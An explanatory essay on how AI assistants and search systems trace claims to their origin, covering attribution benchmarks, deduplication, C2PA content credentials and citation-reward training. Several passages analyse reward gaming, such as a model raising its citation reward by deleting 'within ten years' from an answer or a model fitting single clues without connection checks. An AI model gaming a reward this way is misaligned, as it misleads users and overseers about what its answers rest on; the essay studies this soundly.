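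*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sets a narrower task. Models are given a text, such as a summary of several news stories, and the documents behind it. For each sentence in the text, the model must find the source sentences and identify whether the writer quoted them, compressed them, drew an inference from them or did something else. Eight graduate students spent about 510 hours preparing answers for 5,199 sentences in English and Chinese, starting from GPT-4o's suggestions.

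Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the eleven models, with an overall F1 of 51 out of 100. This is the average of its scores on the two parts of the task, about 64 for finding the source sentences and 39 when it also had to name the relation. A search program had first picked out likely sentences for the models. When they had to work through the full documents without this help, Gemini's overall score fell to 10, while GPT-4o's fell only from 49 to 45.

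Quotations were the easiest relation to recognise and inferences the hardest. Even with the search program's help, GPT-4o labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression. In the bridge story, the change from "need repair" to "unsafe" is a poor inference. A model that mistook it for compression would fail to identify where the claim changed.

The scores are low partly because the right answer was hard to define. The students agreed only moderately on which relation applied, so a perfect score wasn't realistic. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the task was easier than tracing on the open web in one important way, because the model was given the source documents and told that the text came from them. An assistant that has searched, taken notes and passed a summary to another model has to follow evidence through all those changes, and *From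 Agent Traces to Trust* describes doing so reliably as an unsolved problem.

Readers can often learn where a news article's claims came from by recognising its attributions. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested 13 models on this at Santa Clara University. In 43 news stories, trained students had marked 645 statements that a reporter could not have included without a source. Each model had to find these statements, identify the source's type, name and title, and find the passage explaining why the source was worth including, for instance because she saw the event.

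| Model | Statements found | Source's name | Reason for including the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 83% | 52% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77% | 85% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 85% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 86% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 88% | 49% |

The models handled statements with "said" and "according to" well. They were more likely to miss statements that had no quotation marks, used less common verbs, or came from an unnamed group. Three models missed a sentence in which several arrested people said they were confused because officials had let them register to vote.

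The scores for naming sources seem to cover only the statements a model found, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88% on names but found only 62% of the statements. If so, even the best models found a statement and correctly named its source only about two thirds of the time.

The models scored lowest on the reason to include a source, which is what source criticism needs most. An assistant that traces a quotation to "an engineer" still has to establish whether she inspected the bridges or only read about them. But the models were tested with reasoning switched off, and most were already several months old when the results appeared in February 2026. Vincent and colleagues expect newer models and better instructions to change the scores.

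### What search engines have tried

Search engines have the same problem on a larger scale, and Google has tried to solve it through ranking. Follow-up stories normally push the first report down the page within hours. In 2019, Google told its raters to give original reporting the highest mark and announced changes to keep significant original articles prominent for longer.

Google had more than 10,000 raters at the time. It uses their marks to judge whether a change to its ranking system has improved the results, not to move individual pages up or down. Raters also had to consider a publisher's record of original reporting. In Axios' *New Google rules aim to boost original reporting in search results* (2019), Google's head of news, Richard Gingras, said raters should also look into who wrote an article and where it came from. A rater can spend several minutes on that, while a ranking system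 has to approximate the answer from signals it can compute for billions of pages.

There is little public evidence that the change worked. A before-and-after comparison needs a date, and Google didn't give one. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, reported that Danny Sullivan, Google's search spokesman, said there had been several updates with no specific time frame. At that point, the updates hadn't reached Google News. State of Digital Publishing, another trade site, compared publishers' visibility in Google News between August and December 2019. But a publisher can become more visible for many reasons, and its overall visibility doesn't show whether its original stories ranked above copies on other sites. A better test would follow a set of stories with known origins and record where the first report and its copies appeared each day.

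Google called the change a work in progress and not yet perfect, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now gives more preference to original reporting in search*. The Verge's *Google is changing its search algorithm to prioritize original news reporting* said that nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, really knew what the effects would be.

Publishers can also mark the original themselves with a *canonical link*, a line in a web page's code that gives the address search engines should treat as the main version. A newspaper that reprints a wire story with permission can point to the wire service's page. Search engines treat the link as a hint and can choose a different page. The bigger weakness is that the copier has to add it. A syndication partner may do so because its contract requires it, but a site that plagiarises an article has no reason to and can give its own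 page as the main version. Canonical links also identify the preferred copy of a text, not the origin of a claim, so the wire service's page could be correctly marked as canonical and still omit the ten years.

### When removing duplicates removes the origin

Developers have good reasons to remove duplicates from training data. Silcock and colleagues cite one study in which models trained on deduplicated text reproduced about a tenth as much of it word for word. In another, models generated a passage about a thousand times as often when it appeared ten times in the training data as when it appeared once. Removing copies may therefore make a model less likely to repeat the text that appears most often on the web.

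But similarity scores don't show which copy a program should keep when it keeps only one from each group. If it chose at random from the wire story and forty near-identical rewrites, it would keep the wire story one time in 41. Keeping the longest version would often preserve details that others had cut, but it would also favour pages padded with unrelated text. Keeping the earliest version would have attributed the president's speeches to The Daily Stormer.

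Deduplication software is fairly unlikely to discard the agency's long report, because the report doesn't resemble any of the news stories closely enough to be grouped with them. The software is more likely to discard short originals that other sites reprint almost whole, including press releases, wire stories and the local reporter's article about the skipped bridges. It may also mistake a corrected story for a copy of the earlier version and keep the one with the error.

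Search engines that group similar pages can make the same mistakes. A user who sees only one result can't tell that there were forty others, or that some of them included a detail this one lacks.

Deleting the extra pages also destroys the differences a manuscript editor would use to trace the copies. An assistant would do better to group the copies instead. It could count each group as one source, keep every page's address and date, and open several pages in a group when the details matter. This would take very little work for the pages behind a single answer. It would take more for training data, but developers could drop the repeated text and still keep a list of where it appeared.

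## Signed records of origin: C2PA Content Credentials

Comparing texts gives only an estimate of who copied whom. Cameras, editing programs and publishers can reduce the guesswork by attaching a signed record of origin, publicly called Content Credentials, to each file they produce. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). IPTC (2026), in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials*, counts more than 400 members besides a steering committee that includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony.

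### Inside a credential

C2PA calls a single record a *manifest*. C2PA (2026) defines its parts in version 2.3 of the specification, which version 2.4 has since replaced. A manifest contains *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as which camera took a photograph and what an editor did to it. The camera or program signs a list of these assertions, which C2PA calls a "claim". This technical term differs from the ordinary sense of a claim, such as "twelve percent of bridges need repair".

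One assertion contains a cryptographic hash, a number calculated from the image data. Changing a single pixel changes the number, and in practice nobody can construct a second image with the same hash. C2PA calls this a *hard binding*. The signed list contains hashes of the assertions, so a forger who changed a pixel would have to change the image's hash and the list, and would then need a new signature.

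The camera signs with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate that identifies the key's holder. Websites use the same kind of certificate to prove their identity to browsers. C2PA (2025) says it chose established technology so that companies could adopt the standard easily. C2PA keeps a *trust list* of the authorities whose certificates it accepts, and vets products before they can sign under that list.

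### One photograph, from camera to assistant

Suppose the local reporter who found that inspectors had skipped the bridges on the busiest road returns to one of those bridges with a photographer, who takes a picture of a cracked pillar. The camera records its model, the location, a thumbnail and the image's hash in a list. It signs the list and stores the result, called a manifest, inside the image file.

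At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash, records the crop, and names the camera's file as an *ingredient*. It keeps the camera's manifest alongside its own. If the editor had combined two photographs, the new file would list both as ingredients. Software can follow the ingredients back from the published picture to the camera, without having to infer the history from copying mistakes as editors of manuscripts do.

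The camera's signature remains valid, but software can check only the newest manifest's hash against the published picture, because the original pixels are gone. The reader therefore has to trust the editing program's claim that the cropped picture came from the camera's file. The thumbnail helps because a person can compare it with the published picture to see whether they match.

The camera and the editing program both sign as tools, so their signatures don't identify the newspaper. To add its name, the newspaper signs an identity assertion with its own certificate. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, designed this type of assertion. The newspaper can sign a caption, date and location in a similar way. If its website makes smaller versions of the picture for phones, it has to sign each one.

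A user now finds the picture on another site and asks an assistant where it came from. An assistant that receives only the pixels can't see the record, so software called a validator has to read the file first. The validator finds the newest manifest, checks the signature and the certificate, including whether the certificate has been revoked, and recalculates the hashes. If every check passes, the assistant can tell the user which newspaper published the picture, which camera took it and how an editor changed it. It can also compare the signed caption with the caption on the site. This comparison may be the most useful check if someone has reused the picture years later as evidence of a bridge collapse in another country.

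### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that the file has not changed since. If an independent time-stamping service signed too, the credential also proves that the file existed by a certain time.

A valid signature does not prove that the scene or statement is true. C2PA's principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and IPTC tells readers that credentials do not indicate whether content is factually accurate. If the transport agency signed its report, the signature would be valid even if the inspectors had visited only thirty bridges. The signer may not vouch for every assertion, because the specification also allows assertions that the software merely gathered when it made the record.

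A credential also does not prove that the signer was first. C2PA's implementation guidance describes a time-stamp as "proof of existence", which shows that a file existed by a certain date but not how long before then it was made. DMS Retail, the site that plagiarised the *New York Times* article on whales, could have signed its copy and obtained a valid credential. If the *Times* had not signed its article, the plagiarised copy would have been the only signed version.

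Time-stamps partly solve the problem of working out which page came first. An honest time-stamping service won't backdate a file, so if the original publisher and the copier both stamped their files when they published them, the order would be clear.

### Stripped records and screenshots

C2PA deliberately made the data removable, because many ordinary tools remove such information for legitimate reasons. A newspaper's website may strip it when resizing a picture. IPTC notes that LinkedIn displays credentials for an image but removes them from the version it serves, so a reader who downloads that version can't check its credentials. A screenshot also lacks the manifest, because it is a new file with new pixels.

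Publishers can try to restore the connection with what C2PA calls *soft bindings*. One kind is a watermark, an identifier hidden in the pixels. The other is a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture's content so that a slightly altered copy gives a similar result. A validator uses the watermark or fingerprint to look up the original manifest in an online database. Both methods can survive cropping, colour changes, rotation and screenshots.

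The recovered record describes the original picture, so the screenshot's pixels won't match the signed hash. The record is still useful for source tracing, because the aim is to find the original. But both methods sometimes miss a real match or report a false one, and a false match would attach the wrong history to a picture. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail in the database so that people can compare it with the picture they have.

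Watermarking is also hard to standardise. Someone who knows how a watermark works can usually remove it, so companies keep their methods secret. As a result, a validator may have to query each company's service in turn. Adobe has published an open watermark called TrustMark, which could carry a pointer to the right service. It protects against accidental removal of the record, but not deliberate removal.

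### Articles and other text

The standard works best in cases like the photograph, but most claims an assistant encounters are in text. C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3, in January 2026, and the standard also covers PDFs, so the agency could sign its report. Version 2.4 offers three ways to attach a manifest to text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A publisher can add invisible characters to the end of the text, put a block in a comment or header, or place the manifest or a link to it in a web page's code. Encypher wrote the text specification and sells signing services.

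The invisible characters survive copying and pasting only if the person copies the end of the text. Rewriting causes a bigger problem, because a rewritten story is a new text that the old signature doesn't cover. The forty websites could each sign their rewrite and name the wire story as an ingredient, but this would depend on their honesty, as adding a credit or a canonical link does.

Even if they did, the signature would cover the document, not the individual claims in it. A signed article with "unsafe" in the headline would pass every check. Its ingredients might lead the assistant to the wire story and then to the agency's report, which would save a lot of searching. But the assistant would still have to compare the three to find out where the ten years was left out.

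Signed articles also seem to be rare. IPTC's July 2026 list of publicly available C2PA uses includes no news publisher that signs the text of its articles. IPTC's own entry covers only the images on its blog posts. For now, an assistant tracing a written claim mostly has to rely on links, dates and similar wording.

Official bodies may be the most promising place to start, since many claims originate with them. The British government announced a trial of credentials on some of its content in October 2026 (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*, 2026).

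### Who signs, and which platforms notice

IPTC runs a Verified News Publishers List, which validators can use to confirm that a certificate belongs to a real news organisation. IPTC (2024) launched it with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR. IPTC's page for the list now also includes Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and Ireland's RTÉ, and IPTC says more are coming. Of these eight publishers, six are public broadcasters, two are news agencies and none are newspapers.

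The list confirms who a publisher is but doesn't measure the quality of its journalism. It could help against the fake local newspapers that chatbots have cited, because a site posing as the BBC couldn't sign as the BBC. It wouldn't help with a real outlet that rewrites wire stories badly.

A publisher on the list may not sign everything it publishes. According to IPTC, France Télévisions was the first news provider in the world to routinely sign its daily news output, and it publishes its signed 1pm and 8pm programmes on a dedicated page.

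Signing equipment has spread faster. Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony have all released cameras that can sign their files, and Google has added support to its Pixel phones. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to images their AI systems generate. Support still varies within a single brand. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* for individual photographers covered only still images as of December 2026, while IPTC also lists a Sony camcorder that supports the standard.

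Social media platforms have been less reliable. In an article in the AI Incident Database, the *Washington Post* describes generating a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirming that it carried credentials and posting it to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and it made the notice hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025).

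A later audit by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found some improvement. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that in March 2026 LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all images and videos from OpenAI's models. Pinterest missed Google's credentials because Google and OpenAI used different versions of the standard. LinkedIn also recognised everything from Google but nothing from Meta, which marks its images with an older kind of metadata.

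These audits tested whether platforms label AI-made content, so they don't directly measure whether a news photograph's credentials survive an upload. A platform can read the record, display a label and then delete the record. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, conceded to Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent".

### The Nikon revocation

In August 2025, Nikon (2025) brought its signing service to the Z6III, a camera already on sale. Within days, photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

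Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* explains how Horshack got a Nikon Z6III to sign a picture it hadn't taken. He photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with another Z6III that didn't sign its pictures, then moved the memory card to the one that did. He used that camera's multiple-exposure feature to overlay the picture with a new one taken with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing, so the result looked the same as the original picture but had a genuine signature. The online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, accepted it.

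Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It then told users that it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* (2025). Revocation works only if validators check for it, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out. According to heise online's *Photo news*, other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. An assistant that checked only the signature would have accepted them too.

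The cryptography worked, but the camera signed a false record that it had taken the picture. A signature can only show that the record came from the camera. Sony tries to stop people from passing off a photograph of a screen as a real scene, a related problem, by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. False records aren't confined to one manufacturer. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from a Google Pixel phone.

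These forgeries took deliberate effort, while most copied claims involve carelessness rather than forgery. A credential can therefore be good evidence about an ordinary news photograph but too weak to settle a dispute in which someone has a strong motive to cheat.

### Laws on marking AI-made content

Much of the pressure to adopt such records comes from laws about AI-generated content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The requirement applies from August 2026, with some extra time for systems already on the market. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news site whose editor approves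 its AI rewrites would therefore not have to label them.

IPTC's *Industry News* reports that the European AI Office released a code of practice on 10 June 2026, with guidance on how providers should add the metadata. The code recommends combining the metadata with a watermark.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in their output and to offer a free tool for detecting it. A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties to August 2026 and added others. From January 2027, large online platforms must check for standard provenance data in the content they distribute, let users see it, and not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users embed such data.

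A mark shows that a machine made the file, but not where the information in it came from. Neither law would require a mark on the false statement that twelve percent of the bridges are unsafe if a person typed it, but an accurate summary of the agency's own report might carry one if the agency used AI to write it. An assistant that treated AI marks as a warning about accuracy would get both cases wrong. California's rule for platforms could still help with tracing, because a platform that has to preserve provenance data will keep a photographer's record as well as an AI company's.

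### Credentials and the choice of sources

IPTC's list of public uses includes no assistant or search engine that uses credentials when choosing sources. The list only gives examples, so a company could be doing this without appearing on it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make several leading assistants, already have the technical means. All three sit on C2PA's steering committee, and OpenAI offers a public tool for checking where content came from.

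Credentials may be most useful to an assistant for counting sources. If five pages carry the same photograph and their credentials all lead back to one Agence France-Presse file, the assistant can count them as one source without comparing pixels or guessing from dates. Credentials will do little for written claims until publishers sign their articles and list their sources as ingredients.

### Privacy and small publishers

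A signed record can reveal where and exactly when someone took a photograph, which could endanger the photographer or a source. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* discusses the records as new data that others can store and use. The standard lets people redact details, but IPTC warns that many tools don't yet implement redaction well.

IPTC therefore recommends "clean slate stamping", in which a publisher removes all earlier records and signs a new one that contains only what it is willing to attest. This protects people but breaks the chain of ingredients. In the bridge example, the assistant could confirm that the newspaper vouched for the picture but could no longer trace it to the camera. Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom IPTC quotes, accepts the conflict: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." He suggests that photographers prove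 their identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs in public. Newspapers have long handled confidential sources in much the same way, and losing the link to the camera seems reasonable when someone's safety is at stake.

The other objection is that credentials favour large publishers. A certificate for signing under a publisher's identity costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, and IPTC expects most of the expense to come from fitting signing into a newsroom's routine. Small papers can buy software that handles part of the work or use free open-source tools, but the local paper that found the skipped bridges may have nobody to install them.

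Whether a newspaper signs its pictures probably depends more on its budget than its accuracy, so a missing credential is currently almost no evidence that content is unreliable. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be a sign that content might not be trustworthy. An assistant could use a valid credential to confirm where a file came from and ignore a missing one. If it ranked signed pages higher, a broadcaster's signed summary could displace the unsigned local report it was based on.

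## Training models to find and cite the origin

In the controlled experiments, warnings and instructions changed some models' answers but not others'. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used training, which changes the model itself, to counter repetition bias.

### Teaching a model to ignore repetition

The researchers first tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to see which kinds of source they preferred. Each model read two tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables differed in only one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. It couldn't know the answer, and both versions were about equally plausible.

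The researchers measured how much a source label changes the model's choice. Suppose a model gives the first table's version a probability of 50% when neither table names a source. If that rises to 62% when the first table is labeled as coming from a government registry and the second from a social media user, the model's preference for the government source is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever table came first.

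Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution (governments and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (named people and social media users). In the combined ranking, governments came first and newspapers second.

When a social media user's table appeared twice under the same username, all 13 models switched from preferring the government's table to preferring the user's, with an average shift of 30 points. When the two identical tables had different usernames, the shift was 34 points. When both usernames appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. The models were responding mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many users it was attributed to.

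Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option, and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and kept one version unchanged as a "teacher". They trained a second version, the "student", to minimise a number called the loss:

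loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first part of the loss keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second pushes the student to answer as if it had seen each table only once. If the teacher gives the government's version a probability of 70% and the student gives it 40% after reading repeated copies of a rival table, D is about 0.18. If the student gives it 65%, D is about 0.006.

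The training examples came from newspapers and named people, while the test used governments and social media users. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed table by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The student kept 72.5% of the teacher's original preference for the government over no source. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

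The effect carried over to kinds of source the student hadn't seen in training, which is encouraging. But the method preserves a model's existing preferences. If Gemma favors a famous newspaper's rewrite over an unfamiliar transport agency, this training won't correct that. The training also made the student treat identical tables from two users more like a single table under two names. That is appropriate for the forty websites that rewrote the wire story about the bridges, but it could be a mistake if the second table came from a university team that had inspected the bridges itself. Nothing in the training taught the student to tell these cases apart.

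The test was also narrow, with one small model choosing between two tables without reasoning first or writing its own answer. Schuster and colleagues point out that software could simply have deleted the repeated tables in this setting. They didn't test whether the training works on rewrites, which are harder to delete.

### What citation rewards pay for

Assistants also learn to cite through reinforcement learning, and some developers of open models publish their scoring rules. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long research reports. Its main reward comes from rubrics, lists of criteria that another model writes for each question after running a search. A separate reward covers citations.

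To calculate the citation reward, the system splits an answer into claims, and a judge model rates the text cited for each claim on support (1, 0.5 or 0) and relevance (1 or 0). The system combines the two ratings as 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance), then averages the results over all the claims to get a support score. It also calculates a format score, the share of citations that point to text the model retrieved. The citation reward is 0.6 times the support score plus 0.4 times the format score.

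The table applies this rule to answers that make one claim about the bridges. Its results hold if every cited page is relevant and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Claim in the answer | Cited page | Support | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve percent need repair within ten years | The agency's report | Full | 1.0 |
| Twelve percent need repair within ten years | An accurate copy of the report's findings | Full | 1.0 |
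| Twelve percent need repair within ten years | The wire story, which omits the ten years | Partial | 0.8 |
| Twelve percent need repair | The wire story | Full | 1.0 |
| Twelve percent are unsafe | A rewrite that says "unsafe" | Full | 1.0 |
| Twelve percent are unsafe | The agency's report | None | 0.4 |

Citing a faithful copy gets the same reward as citing the origin. Worse, a model that has cited the wire story for the full claim can raise its reward from 0.8 to 1.0 either by finding the agency's report or by deleting "within ten years" from its answer, which takes no searching. And if a model is going to call the bridges unsafe, it gets the highest reward by citing a page that contains the same error.

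The rubrics could correct some of this. If the search behind a rubric found the agency's report, one criterion might require the ten-year period. The rubric-writing model also compares several answers during training and adds criteria against faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. It could add one against citing a rewrite, but only if it identified the page as a rewrite. The citation reward may not matter much. When Shao and colleagues continued one training run both with and without it, the two versions performed about equally well.

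Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted the same reward in *DEEPRUBRIC*. They gather evidence on a topic first, then write both the question and its rubric from that evidence. Their model matched DR Tulu's average on three benchmarks with about a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but used a more complicated format score, part of which rises with the number of different retrieved texts an answer cites, up to six. Other things being equal, citing six rewrites of the agency's report earns about 0.07 more citation reward than citing the report itself once. Citations make up a fifth of the total reward, so the difference is tiny, but it wrongly favors the rewrites over the original.

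The judge's instructions may also favour copies, because they describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to part of the source. A rewrite may contain the answer's sentence nearly word for word, while a reader of the agency's report might have to work out the twelve percent from a table.

During training, the model searched only Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, which limited what it could learn about finding origins. It never had to choose between a wire story and other outlets' rewrites of it. On general subjects, it learned to cite Wikipedia, which forbids original research and so isn't meant to be the origin of any claim.

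### Chains of facts and declared sources

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reward models for building connected chains of evidence, which sounds much closer to source tracing. Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), breaks a hard question into simple facts. Suppose the question is who leads the agency that found that twelve percent of bridges need repair. One fact is that a certain agency made the finding, and another is that a certain person leads it. To earn full marks, the answer must name the agency and its leader and cite pages that support both facts, and the facts must connect to the final answer.

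The chain links facts to each other, not pages to the pages they copied, so a model could cite a rewrite instead of the original for every fact and still get a full score.

The experiments also show how an origin reward can fail. When the researchers removed the connection check, the model learned to find things that fitted single clues but were unrelated to the answer. Its score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, fell from 50.2 to 44.0. The score fell to 40.8 when every attempt could earn the extra reward, instead of only those with the right final answer. The system also reads at most 20 cited addresses per answer, to stop models from collecting rewards by citing many pages.

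*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses "source" differently, to mean whether an answer came from the model's memory or from retrieved text. Each time the model searches, it also writes down what it remembers about the query, without seeing its earlier reasoning. It later declares which of the two it used, and part of the reward depends on whether the answer matches that source. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way relied on fabricated evidence in about 4% of cases, compared with 16% for the earlier method Search-R1.

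An answer taken from the rewrite containing "unsafe" would correctly count as retrieved, so SOAR's reward doesn't favour origins either. But a developer could adapt the idea by having a model label each page as an origin or a copy and then checking the labels.

### Recovering the paper an author cited

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to an origin reward in *ATTRICITE*. They took passages from computer science papers, hid the citation in each, and trained a model to find the cited paper. The model, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, searches the Semantic Scholar index. It has five actions per passage, such as running a search, reading a paper or selecting its answer.

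The reward is 1 if the model selects the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each passage. Training makes attempts like those that scored above the group's average more likely, and attempts like those that scored below it less likely. If all eight fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them.

If a model has a 20% chance of finding a claim's origin on each attempt, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 83% of the time. At 5% this falls to 34%, and at 1% to 8%. When origins are hard to find, developers may therefore need to start with easier cases or with fine-tuning on worked examples, as DR Tulu's developers did.

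Choi and colleagues trained on only 350 passages from 2024 papers and tested on 299 from 2025 papers. None of the test's target papers had appeared in the 2024 collection.

| System | Found the cited paper |
|---|---|
| First result for a fixed query | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 49.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7% |
| AttriCite | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% |

The fixed query was the first eight meaningful words of the passage. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 32.8% in a single run, but more than half of its attempts ended in an error, so that figure is a poor measure of how well it recognises sources.

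Most of AttriCite's gain came from better searching. The cited paper appeared in its search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6% before training. When the paper appeared, the model selected it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. Accuracy also rose on 143 medical passages, from 42.9% to 54.1%, without any medical training examples. The researchers didn't compare their method with fine-tuning on successful searches, so reinforcement learning may not have been necessary.

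They also tried adding 0.1 to the reward whenever the cited paper appeared in the search results, even if the model then chose another. With the 350 passages, this reduced accuracy to 52.0%. With 1,000 passages, the two rewards did about equally well. The experiment tried only one size of bonus, but it gives no reason to expect that partial credit for getting close to an origin would help.

### Is the cited paper the origin?

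The cited paper is often not the original source of the claim, and the reward cannot detect this. Reviewers who checked 100 of the passages found that the cited paper directly supported the author's statement in 68 and partly supported it in five. In most of the rest, it gave background or was only related to the topic. For 15 passages, the reviewers could think of another plausible source.

In one test passage, the author wrote that FlashAttention, a technique used in language models, saves memory, and cited the paper on its second version. In all three runs, both the untrained and the trained model chose the paper that introduced the technique, and the test marked each choice wrong. Choi and colleagues regard this as a real error because the task was to find the version the author cited. Someone who wanted to know where the memory savings were first reported would probably prefer the models'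 answer.

A bigger worry is that scientists' citations can be biased. Greenberg found that scientists writing about muscle disease mostly ignored contrary evidence. A model trained to reproduce such citations would be rewarded for repeating the bias. It would also learn to cite a review whenever a scientist had cited one instead of the experiment.

The task is easier than tracing a claim on the web because the researchers kept a passage only if a search using its own words returned the cited paper among the first 20 results. This filter is sensible for a benchmark, since nobody can learn much from impossible questions, but it removes cases like the bridges, where a user who has read the word "unsafe" is looking for a report worded in terms of repair.

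AttriCite's instructions include a tracing step. If the model comes across a paper that cites the one it wants, it should go to that paper's references and search for the target instead. A similar instruction could tell an assistant to follow the wire story's credit line to the agency. In the bridge example, though, a model might need to search, open a rewrite, open the wire story, find the report and open it. That would use all five actions before it could select anything.

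### Citing from memory

*CITE PRETRAIN* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to name the documents they learned a fact from, which lets them cite sources even when they answer without searching. The simple version of the method adds each document's title to the end of its text, so that the model learns the two together. This works for passages the model can repeat word for word, but less well for facts it has to paraphrase or combine.

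Researchers generated two kinds of extra training examples. In some, the model was given the name of a document and had to answer questions about its contents. In others, it was given facts and had to name the documents they came from. On models with three and seven billion parameters, this improved citation precision by up to 30 percentage points over adding titles alone. The models could cite only titles that existed in the collection, so they couldn't invent a document, but they could still name the wrong one.

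If the training data contained the agency's report and forty rewrites of it, the model could learn to connect the twelve percent figure with any of the 41 titles. The researchers merged near-duplicates under one title, but that title could belong to a copy. For long answers, the tests also accepted any cited document that supported the claim. To teach a model to cite origins this way, developers would have to record which document each fact came from before training the model.

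OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match parts of a finished answer word for word. This can show a user that a striking phrase was in the training data, but the matching passage may be a copy of the original source. If the answer says that twelve percent of bridges "are unsafe", an exact search will find the rewrites and miss the agency's report. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that document.

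### Telling models to prefer primary sources

No published training run seems to have rewarded a model for citing a claim's original source. Anthropic describes related work in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering article from June 2025. It says that early versions of its research assistant chose content farms over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower in search results, and that adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. Anthropic also had a model grade the assistant's reports, partly on whether they used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones.

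The article presents this only as a way to evaluate the assistant, but a developer could also use the grade as a training reward. It would be a crude reward, because the origin of a claim isn't always a primary source. A grader who preferred primary sources in general could mark down an answer for citing the engineer's comparison of four reports, even though the claim that the backlog has doubled originated in that comparison.

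### What an origin reward would need

The hardest requirement to meet is a large set of claims with known origins. Developers could build small artificial webs in which they decide who copies whom, as *LaunderBench* did. The labels would be exact and easy to produce, but a model might learn quirks of the artificial pages instead of how to trace a claim. On the real web, software that detects copies could group similar pages and suggest an origin for a person to confirm. Official statistics may be the best place to begin, because many news stories repeat a figure from a dated release by a named body.

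A label should also allow for more than one web address, because an archived copy of the agency's report, or a page that reproduces all of it, should count as the report. If the agency later corrects the figure, the right version depends on the question. For the claim that twelve percent of the bridges are unsafe, the right answer is that nobody established it. If the model were rewarded only for naming an origin, it would learn to name one even for claims like this.

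The reward should also credit citations of secondary writers who checked the claim. Rubrics like DR Tulu's could do this because they already vary by question. For a question about whether the bridges are getting worse, a criterion could give the engineer's comparison at least as much credit as any single report. Another criterion could be whether the cited writer added anything that a copyist could not have.

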